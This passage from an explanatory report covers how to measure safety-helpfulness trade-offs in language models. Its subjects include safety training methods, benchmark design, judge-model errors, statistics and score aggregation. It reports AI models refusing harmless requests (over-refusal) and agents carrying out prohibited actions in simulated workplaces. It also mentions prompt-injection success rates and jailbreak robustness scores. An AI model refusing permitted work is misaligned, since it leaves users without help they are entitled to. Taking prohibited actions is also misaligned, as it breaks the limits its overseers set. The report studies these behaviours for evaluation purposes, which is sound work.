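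The LoRA result shows that a safe version of s1.1-7B can keep its reasoning ability, but not that restating the examples preserved it. The original examples had no effect on safety with LoRA, even though ten of them were enough to teach refusal when training changed all the weights. Something other than wording must differ between these runs, perhaps the size of the updates.

Chance may also have affected the results. Training on 600 original examples gave an accuracy of 16.4% in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments and 29.0% in another that appears to have used the same settings.

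SAVeR² comes closer to improving safety without weakening reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and giving useful advice. It also trains on mathematics and programming problems and applies gradient projection. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average reasoning score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The average reasoning score rose by 1.5 points in a smaller model and by 0.5 in a larger one.

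These averages hide some losses. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It is also unclear how much projection contributed. Without it, the MATH-500 score was 90.6 instead of 93.1, a difference of about 12 problems out of 500, and the programming score was about one point lower. Such small differences could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from including mathematics and programming in safety training.

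### The wording of refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* traces many false refusals to a small feature of the training data. A typical example of a refusal starts with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives reasons. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the safety examples were worded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the models complied with these percentages of requests:

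| Safety examples | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Friendly greeting, then reasons | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Reasons only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reasons that name the request | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

Dropping the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless prompts by 32 points on XSTest and 19 on OKTest. Surprisingly, the greeting "Thank you for asking!" caused almost as many false refusals as the stock sentence, even though it has nothing to do with refusal. Any fixed opening seems to make a model more likely to base its response on superficial cues.

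Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but compliance with harmless requests about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed.

Despite the improvement, compliance with harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral-7B. A rise of this size in one model could be chance, but a rise in both makes a small loss of safety more likely. On four tests that included jailbreaks, the models trained only on reasons were as safe as the others. Most of the false refusals therefore did not make the models safer, and a developer could avoid them by editing a few hundred training examples.

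### Declining to answer instead of guessing

A similar choice arises when a model does not know an answer. It can guess and risk being wrong, or it can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common scoring rules push developers towards models that guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining.

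OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a post with the same title, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini first. If each wrong answer deducts k points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75k per 100 questions and the newer model scores 22 − 26k. These scores are equal when k is about 0.04, so o4-mini is better only if the harm from about 25 wrong answers is less than the benefit of one right answer. The models differ in other ways too, so the table does not isolate the effect of declining more often, but it shows that a model can make far fewer errors with only slightly lower accuracy.

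Reasoning may help a model recognise what it does not know. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, two early reasoning models declined to answer more often than the non-reasoning models tested. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, almost never declined, so reasoning alone is not enough.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. The model gets one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

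p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, and one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point.

Stating the target matters as much as the penalty. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the target t is 0.5 and decline when t is 0.9. Without the target, it has to behave the same way in both cases, so a bold model suits some users and a cautious one suits others. If the question includes the target, the same model can suit both. Part of the conflict therefore arises because the model isn't told what the user wants.

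The proposal works only if a model can accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be right. Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives and do not present an experiment that trains a model under the new scoring.

### Costs to a third property

A method that protects two properties can worsen a third that it does not account for. Suppose privacy has the gradient gC = (1, −1) in the earlier example. The original step along (3, 1) would have lowered the privacy loss by 0.02, but the projected step along (1, 2), which protects algebra, raises it by 0.01.

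SAVeR² had a cost of this kind. Sun and colleagues measured how often versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused harmless prompts in three tests, and compared this with average safety:

| Version | False refusals (%) | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with rewards for answering harmless prompts | 22.3 | 96.0 |

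The safety scores in the paper's main results match those in the fourth row, so the model that kept nearly all its reasoning ability refused almost half of these harmless prompts. The extra rewards more than halved the false refusals but lowered the safety score by 3 points. The resulting model outperforms STAR-1 on both measures, but it still refuses far more harmless prompts than the original model. Xie and colleagues appear to report false refusals only for the models trained on the original safety examples, so restating the examples could cause a similar increase in false refusals.

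*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) measures more properties than most studies. Its method, MOSAIC, trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or payment systems. The agent makes a plan, can write out a safety check, and then either acts or refuses. During training, a judge model compares four attempts at the same task in pairs and rewards the attempts that win. The judge can therefore favour an agent that refuses a harmful task immediately over one that stops halfway through.

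In the table below, the harm score measures how far a model gets with harmful tasks. The last column multiplies the share of harmless tasks a model attempted by its average score on those it attempted, so refused tasks count as zero.

| Model | Harm score, before and after | Harmless tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
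| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.44 → 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (instructions only) | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5 (instructions only) | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.68 → 0.55 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B improved on both measures. It also leaked private information in 26% of cases, down from 32%, and became slightly more helpful on the same test. Phi-4 became more useful but less safe, and hidden instructions in a prompt succeeded against it 28% of the time, up from 19%. Agarwal and colleagues say that MOSAIC did not reduce the usefulness of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but both models began to refuse about a fifth or more of the harmless tasks in this test.

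The safety check cannot explain every gain. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used it in only 0.1% of its turns, yet its completion rate on another set of harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%. The model had been getting stuck in long chains of thought, and MOSAIC's penalty for long responses probably fixed that.

Most of these methods have been tried only on small open models, which have more room to improve. On one test of harmful requests, DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave safe final answers 51%, 72% and 85% of the time before Sun and colleagues trained them. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, started at 95%, and SAVeR² raised this to 99%. When a large model can gain only a few percentage points in safety, even a modest increase in false refusals could outweigh the benefit.

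## Choosing tests and comparisons that can reveal a trade-off

Outside researchers can send prompts to a frontier model, but they usually cannot retrain it or see its weights. To measure a change's side effects under these conditions, a benchmark has to compare two versions of a system that differ in one known way. It has to test both the property the change should improve and the properties it might damage. The prompts must be hard enough to show differences between the versions, and there must be enough of them to rule out chance.

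Researchers have built many of these parts separately, but combining them for frontier models is still a proposal, since Stanford HAI found no shared framework for measuring trade-offs. The comparison could take three forms. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.

| Comparison | What it can show | Access needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model under changed settings | Side effects of an instruction, a reasoning setting or a filter | Ordinary access for most settings, the developer's help for filters | Separate experiments, some on commercial models |
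| Checkpoints before and after an intervention | Side effects of that training | The developer runs both checkpoints | Experiments on small open models; a common rule for publishing the differences is a proposal |
| One intervention at several strengths | How fast one property worsens as another improves | Depends on the intervention | Experiments mostly on open models; a shared version is a proposal |

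### Changing the settings of one model

The easiest comparison for outside researchers is between two settings of one model, because the weights stay the same. They can send the same prompts with and without an added safety instruction, or at two levels of reasoning effort, and compare how often the model complies with harmful requests, refuses harmless ones and answers correctly.

Testing for only one kind of error can miss a larger problem. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, measures both how often a model makes a diagnosis on too little information and how often it declines to make one when it has enough. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed too early in 24.2% of cases. The rate fell to 18.9% with a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, then rose to 23.2% with 2,048. The model also declined to diagnose in about 71% of the cases with enough information, and the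 reasoning budget made little difference to that rate.

Even this simple design can go wrong if the settings are tested at different times. *Late but Valuable* (2026) collected answers at medium effort about 13 hours after those at low effort, and warns that a change in the provider's service could have affected the comparison. Alternating between settings from one prompt to the next would largely avoid this. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that turning reasoning on or off can also alter the model's template or standing instructions, so it bases its claims about the amount of reasoning on token budgets instead.

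Filters are harder for outsiders to test because outsiders usually cannot turn them off. The AILuminate safety test has results with and without external filters, but for different models, so the results do not isolate the filters' effect. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators assess their models. The access companies give may include versions with the fewest safety measures. An evaluator with such a version could count how many harmless requests the filters block.

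This design cannot measure the side effects of training. If an added safety instruction makes a model refuse more harmless requests, that result doesn't show whether its earlier safety training did the same.

### Testing before and after training

Only the developer of a frontier model has the checkpoints from before and after each training stage. The developer could test both and publish the differences without releasing any weights.

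Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, developed much of the necessary method on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He then measured how often the models declined resources or influence they did not need, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. This checked that the tests could detect a change known to be there. It was not a study of trade-offs, because the harmful advice was not an attempt to improve anything.

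Kaplan also checked whether the tests showed a difference when none existed. Every version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On the questions about resources and influence, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. It was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

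His other useful precaution was to train a control model on the same amount of correct advice. Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. Without the control, the harmful advice would seem to have caused the whole 25-point fall. With it, about a third of the fall appears to come from fine-tuning of any kind, although the 8-point drop in the control could be due to chance. For safety training, the equivalent control is a model given the same amount of training on harmless questions.

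A developer that tests its own models could choose a pair of checkpoints that makes the results look good, or train on the test questions. An outside organisation could guard against both by keeping the prompts secret until the developer has committed to two checkpoints, then scoring the answers without knowing which checkpoint produced them. The result would still come from a single training run, since few developers would repeat an expensive run just to measure how much the side effects vary.

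### Trying several strengths

Testing an intervention at one strength can miss a side effect entirely. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers to Kaplan's questions about resources and influence changed in Qwen, in percentage points, compared with the control:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
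| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, but gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, so a benchmark should test reasoning models with reasoning on and off where the developer allows it. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning did not consistently improve safety decisions in open models of moderate size, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

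The strength of steering also affects what a comparison shows. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards refusal along several directions in their activations. As the steering became stronger, the models refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike. The directions had distinguishable effects at moderate strength but almost identical effects at high strength. A developer who tested only the strongest setting would wrongly conclude that the choice of direction does not matter.

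A curve also allows fairer comparisons between methods. Suppose method A gives a model 95 for safety and 70 for usefulness, while method B gives it 90 and 80. Neither method is better on both measures. If applying A less strongly gives 90 and 85, then A is the better choice for anyone who needs a safety score of 90.

Such a curve needs more than two points, because the effect may not be steady. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models the same 285 prompts at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort reduced the behaviour under study in several models, but no pattern held for all of them. Performance at one setting may also be a poor guide to performance at another. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested content filters under three definitions of unsafe content. The filter Qwen3Guard did best under the strictest definition, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm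 and false alarms, fell by 19.2% under the loosest.

Outsiders can vary a model's reasoning budget or give it increasingly strict safety instructions, but they would need the developer's help to vary the amount of safety training in a frontier model.

### Prompts that differ only in intent

A poor choice of prompts can make a comparison misleading. If the harmful prompts in a test are also longer and more technical than the harmless ones, a model may be reacting to those features instead of the danger.

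OpenSafeIntent, a benchmark Uppaal and colleagues published in July 2026, addresses this with matched sets of prompts. Each set contains harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, with the topic and level of detail kept as similar as possible. Each also includes four rewordings of the ambiguous prompt, so the 115 sets contain 805 prompts. Language models wrote and filtered the prompts, and four people then checked them, judging about 98% of the ambiguous ones to be open to both good and bad uses.

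The matching allows a stricter measure of safety, the share of sets in which a model answers all three versions safely. Suppose model A answers two of the three versions safely in every set, while model B answers all three safely in two thirds of the sets and none safely in the rest. Both give safe answers 67% of the time, but on the stricter measure A scores zero and B scores 67%. Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely more often.

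Small changes in wording can affect whether a model answers safely. When Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five wordings of the same ambiguous request, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases and all five were unsafe in 21%. In the remaining 25%, safety depended on the wording. According to *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), over-refusal tests mostly score each prompt on its own, so they can miss this kind of variation. If a test uses only one wording per task, a result caused by the phrasing can therefore be mistaken for a side effect.

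Uppaal and colleagues also looked for the cause of unsafe answers. They gave each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked whether a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal was appropriate. Some models often chose a full answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. GPT-5.4 more often identified that its answer should have been limited. Failing to identify a risk and identifying it but still answering unsafely call for different training, which may have different side effects.

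The published results compare released models, so they show only associations. To find side effects, a developer could test a model on the same prompt sets before and after safety training. If its answers to the malicious versions became safer while its answers to the harmless versions became less useful, differences in topic or difficulty could not explain the change.

### Long tasks with tools

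Matched tests also exist for agents. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces. The benchmark has 35 scenarios in seven domains, such as finance and software operations, and conversations average 14.7 turns. A second language model plays the user and adapts to what the agent does.

Each run ends in one of five outcomes. The agent may complete or refuse a permitted task, or it may carry out or refuse a prohibited action. In the fifth outcome, a technical failure cuts the run short. Where possible, the benchmark checks what happened in the simulated workplace instead of relying on what the agent said, so an agent that promises not to share a file and then shares it fails.

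Some prohibited tasks have a "safe twin" that changes only the fact that makes the action wrong. For example, one version asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outsider without approval, and its twin asks it to send the same report to an authorised colleague. An agent that refuses both is merely cautious. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Carried out prohibited action | Completed safe twin | Refused safe twin |
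|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 95 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 74 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 98 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 85 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 70 | 29 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 62 | 32 |

Across all 13 models, those that carried out more prohibited actions also tended to refuse more permitted ones, with a correlation of about +0.94. Capability is a likely reason, because an agent has to keep track of permissions to get either decision right. Comparing only Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama would suggest a trade-off, since Claude was safer but refused more permitted tasks.

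The exact figures call for some caution because Llama's figures in the last two columns add up to 107%. They should total at most 100%, since a task can't count as both completed and refused.

Long conversations revealed failures that short ones missed. GPT-4o carried out prohibited actions in 5% of runs when the conversation lasted one turn and in 22% at full length. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate rose from 12% to 41%, although it scored 98.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks in *aiXamine*. An intervention could therefore look harmless in single-prompt tests and still weaken an agent.

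Repeating each run also reveals more failures. When Asif and colleagues ran each test configuration once, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of them. When they ran each one ten times, it failed at least once in 11%. If every configuration had the same 3% chance of failing, ten runs would have exposed failures in about 26%. The failures must therefore cluster in certain configurations, which a benchmark with few scenarios could easily leave out.

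### Scores that are already near the top

A test can show little improvement if models already get nearly everything right. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) combines five tests to compare safety between developers. One covers social bias, three cover harmful requests, and XSTest covers both harmful compliance and over-refusal. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98. A successor to the best of these can score at most 0.02 higher, however much safer it is.

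The average can also hide a side effect. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse 18 more of every 100 safe prompts in XSTest. Safe prompts make up 250 of the 450, so if all prompts count equally, the model's XSTest score falls by 10 points. If all five tests count equally, the overall average falls by only 2 points, and a gain of 2.5 points on each of the other tests would cancel the loss. A benchmark for trade-offs therefore has to report over-refusal separately, whether or not it also combines scores.

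Harder prompts would spread the scores out again, but requests near the border between harmless and harmful are also the hardest for people and judge models to label.

### Errors by judge models

Judge models identify refusals more reliably than harm. The two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas compared disagreed about harm mostly when answers offered indirect help or began with a safety warning.

Uppaal and colleagues found a similar weakness when four people rated the harm of 120 answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Their judge model was too lenient on answers to ambiguous prompts, where a conflict between safety and usefulness is most likely. Its ratings of those answers were 0.71 points lower than the human average, compared with 0.08 points lower for clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts.

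A judge can be consistent without being accurate. When Kaplan's judge rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. But when tested on medical answers already known to be harmful or correct, it made no errors on the correct ones and recognised only 77% of the harmful ones.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel when it makes the same ones before and after an intervention. This is true of an error that shifts both scores equally, but missed harm also shrinks the measured difference:

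measured change = (s + t − 1) × true change

Here s is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels correctly, and t is the same share for safe answers. If s = 0.77 and t = 1, a real 10-point rise in unsafe answers shows up as a 7.7-point rise.

The danger is greater when an intervention changes how answers look. Suppose training teaches a model to add warnings, but it still gives unsafe answers 10% of the time. If the judge catches 80% of the unsafe answers before training and 50% after it, the measured rate falls from 8% to 5% even though the model is no safer. To detect this, people should check a sample of answers from each version and estimate the judge's error rates for each version.

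### How many prompts a benchmark needs

Suppose two versions of a model each answer about 90% of harmless prompts, and a developer wants to detect a two-point difference. If each version gets its own 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance gap, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 points

A two-point difference is then only about 1.5 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 5,000 prompts per version, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, so the same difference is about 3.3 standard errors. The developer needs about 3,500 prompts per version to detect a difference of this size 80% of the time.

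Giving both versions the same prompts makes the test much more sensitive, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. Prompts that both versions answer, or both refuse, add no noise to the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 shared prompts, only the old version answers 40 and only the new version answers 20. The difference is still two points, but its standard error is

√((0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02²)/1,000) ≈ 0.0077, or 0.77 points

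The difference is now about 2.6 standard errors, and about 1,200 prompts would be enough to detect it 80% of the time. The reduction in prompts depends on how often the two versions agree. Two checkpoints of one model will probably agree more often than models from different companies.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not, nor are questions about the same passage. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error about three times as large, equivalent to having one ninth as many independent questions. OpenSafeIntent's 805 prompts form only 115 independent sets. If two models were each safe across about half the sets, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so the benchmark is better at detecting large differences than small side effects.

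Asking each question several times reduces the noise from a model's random choices but not the noise from having too few questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

### False alarms among many comparisons

A benchmark with nine dimensions has 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs to check for correlations. Even if none of the dimensions were related, testing each pair at the 5% level would flag 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 pairs on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. When testing for side effects, each pair has to be tested in both directions, so nine interventions, each aimed at one dimension and checked against the other eight, would require 72 comparisons. If there were no real side effects, these would produce 3.6 false alarms on average.

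The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *aiXamine* gives 121 models nine scores each, which makes 36 pairs and lowers the threshold to about 0.14%. A single correlation would be significant at about 0.18 in either direction, but under this correction it has to reach about 0.3. The −0.39 correlation between jailbreak robustness and over-refusal scores is still significant, by a wide margin, but the −0.22 for safety alignment, which already looked weak, is not.

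*evalci* (2026), a free library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/36, the next with 5%/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits an early search for possible side effects.

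The simple correction for 36 pairs sets a stricter threshold, so a benchmark needs about twice as many prompts to detect the same two-point difference 80% of the time. Its organisers can avoid most of that increase by naming a few likely side effects before testing, such as over-refusal after safety training, and checking any other apparent side effect on a fresh set of prompts.

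## Summarising several scores without hiding the conflict

A buyer comparing models on nine scores has to pick one model, so they must summarise the scores somehow. Most summaries involve a judgement about how much of one property to trade for another, even when nobody states it.

Three of the invented models from the earlier comparison illustrate how much the choice of summary matters. On a scale that now runs from 0 to 1, model A scores 0.95 for safety and 0.60 for usefulness, B scores 0.90 and 0.85, and D scores 0.70 and 0.95.

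### Weighted averages and minimum thresholds

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. If safety has weight w, the totals are

A: 0.60 + 0.35w

B: 0.85 + 0.05w

D: 0.95 − 0.25w

With equal weights, B scores highest at 0.875, followed by D at 0.825 and A at 0.775. D leads when the weight on safety, w, is below a third, and A overtakes B when w passes about 0.83. At that weight, one point of safety counts as much as five points of usefulness, and a buyer who switches from B to A loses five points of usefulness for each point of safety gained.

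Models with different scores can have the same average. A model with 0.75 for safety and 1.00 for usefulness would also average 0.875, although it complies with two and a half times as many harmful requests as B.

Even with equal weights, a property whose scores vary more has more influence on the ranking. Among the 20 best models in *aiXamine*, scores for jailbreak robustness range from 47 to 99.5, while scores for coping with unfamiliar styles of text range only from 82 to 92. Jailbreak robustness therefore affects the ranking far more.

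A minimum threshold, or floor, rules out any model that scores below it on one property, however well the model scores on the others.

| Floor for safety | Floor for usefulness | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | None | A, B and D |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.92 | None | A |
| None | 0.90 | D |
| 0.92 | 0.80 | None |

Floors suit properties that nothing else can make up for. A hospital may decide that no amount of helpfulness makes up for leaking patients' records. But a floor gives no credit for scoring above it, and it turns tiny differences into a pass or a fail. B passes a safety floor of 0.90 and fails one of 0.91, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

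### Too many models on the frontier

The Pareto frontier needs no weights or floors, but it often leaves too many models to choose from. Models A, B and D, for example, are all on it.

The problem grows with the number of properties. If scores on different properties were unrelated, a given model would beat another on every property a quarter of the time with two properties, but only once in 512 times with nine. Out of 20 such models, about 4 would typically be on the frontier with two properties and about 19 with nine.

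The scores in *aiXamine* fit this pattern, with 19 of its 20 best models on the frontier. The exception is Qwen3.5-4B, which scores lower than the largest Qwen3.5 model on all nine measures. Two others are on the frontier only because of small leads. Qwen3.5-35B has a 0.1-point lead on one score, and Grok 4.1 Fast leads GPT-5 mini by 0.3 points on two scores but trails it on the other seven. Treating such small differences as ties would remove both and leave 17 models. A buyer can shorten the list further by comparing models only on the few properties that matter for the intended use.

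### Hypervolume

Hypervolume gives one number to a whole set of models, or to one model at several settings. With two scores, each model covers the rectangle between its scores and a chosen reference point. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three scores it is a volume, and the same idea extends to any number. For A, B and D with the reference point (0, 0), it is

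0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.865

The first term is D's rectangle, the second is what B adds to it, and the third is what A adds to both.

The measure's main attraction is that a set of models that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020, *The Hypervolume Indicator*). This makes it a reasonable way to track whether the field is getting better at managing trade-offs. Adding model E from the earlier comparison (0.95 and 0.88), for example, would raise the hypervolume from 0.865 to 0.885.

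When neither set dominates, the choice of reference point can determine which set scores higher. Suppose one company sells A and D and another sells only B. Measured from (0, 0), the first company wins by 0.815 to 0.765. Measured from (0.5, 0.5), the second wins by 0.140 to 0.115, because moving the reference point reduces the credit for being extremely good at one thing and mediocre at another. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which moving the reference point changes a lead of 44 to 40 into a loss of 48 to 49.

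*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) points out that a model below the reference point on any score adds nothing to the area. The reference point can therefore act as a hidden minimum for each score. That paper sets it below the worst score on each dimension by a tenth of the range, which for A, B and D gives (0.675, 0.565). B then accounts for most of the area, and removing A or D would hardly change it. With the reference point at (0, 0), removing D reduces the area most.

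Guerreiro and colleagues note that rescaling a score does not change which set is larger. Switching from proportions to percentages turns 0.865 into 8,650 but leaves the order the same, provided the reference point is rescaled too. A nonlinear change of scale can alter the order. For example, an evaluator might reasonably score safety so that every halving of the failure rate earns the same credit. Removing A then lowers the summary value most and removing D lowers it least, which is the reverse of the original order.

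Hypervolume is therefore more useful for tracking the frontier over several years, with the scales and reference point fixed in advance, than for choosing a model.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of scales by averaging each model's ranks across all properties. A, B and D then tie with an average rank of 2. Adding model C (0.80 and 0.84), which B dominates, leaves B's average at 2 but worsens A's and D's to 2.5. B becomes the sole leader even though the scores of A, B and D have not changed.

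In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same instability in real results. They ranked 23 language models on 57 academic subjects using accuracy, speed and other measures. In 44 of the subjects, they found a case where adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, for example, adding a Llama 2 model moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

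Comparing models in pairs and preferring the one that wins on more measures avoids this problem, but it can produce a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so there was no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they were searching for combinations that produce one, so cycles are less common on a typical leaderboard than this suggests.

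A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 underlies both problems. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible combination of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third. There are exceptions when the rankings follow certain patterns. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them one such pattern held for all 57 subjects.

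The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of the scores themselves, because the average uses the size of the differences, which is lost when scores are converted to ranks. But somebody has to decide how points on one scale compare with points on another.

### How much the weights matter in practice

The researchers behind *aiXamine* tested this by ranking their 15 best models under six sets of weights. One weighted all nine scores equally, and the others reflected the priorities of different users. The healthcare weights, for instance, emphasise hallucination, privacy and safety. These are some of the resulting ranks:

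| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Coding | Customer service | Content moderation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o moved the most, by 13 places, because it has the best privacy score and one of the worst scores for jailbreak robustness. GPT-5 mini never fell below third.

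Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. With equal weights, less than seven points separate the first model from the fifteenth, so a small change in score can move a model several places. GPT-4o's weighted score, however, fell by more than seven points, from 80.3 for research to 73.1 for coding.

The researchers then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and ranked all their models under each. The broad order held up fairly well. On average, a random set of weights reversed the order of about 11% of pairs of models compared with equal weights. One of the same four models came first in 82% of the draws, but eight different models came first at least once. A typical draw gives nearly a third of the total weight to a single property, which makes the test harsher than it sounds, but including weak models that lose to the leaders under almost any weights makes it easier.

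An overall score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't tell a hospital which of the strong ones to buy.

### ImpactBench

A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tests how chatbots affect the people who use them. It collects 809 metrics from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Of the metrics, 460 check for a helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to think a problem through, and 349 check that the model avoids a harmful one, such as excessive flattery.

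For each metric, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for up to six turns and pushed the chatbot towards failure. A judge model then decided whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten chatbots produced 48,540 conversations.

The chatbots showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The gap was widest in some of the areas where people might most want advice. On physical health, the chatbots passed 72.9% of the tests of helpful behaviour but only 34.9% of the tests of avoiding harmful behaviour, mostly because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without involving a doctor. A single combined health score would hide the difference between these two results.

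Across the ten models, the two kinds of score rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so there is no sign here that the more helpful models were more harmful.

The ranking depended on the weights, though less than in *aiXamine*. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues first counted every conversation equally, then gave every benchmark equal weight. The order for helpful behaviour didn't change. For avoiding harm, these were the top four:

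| Model | Every conversation equal | Every benchmark equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 59.3 |

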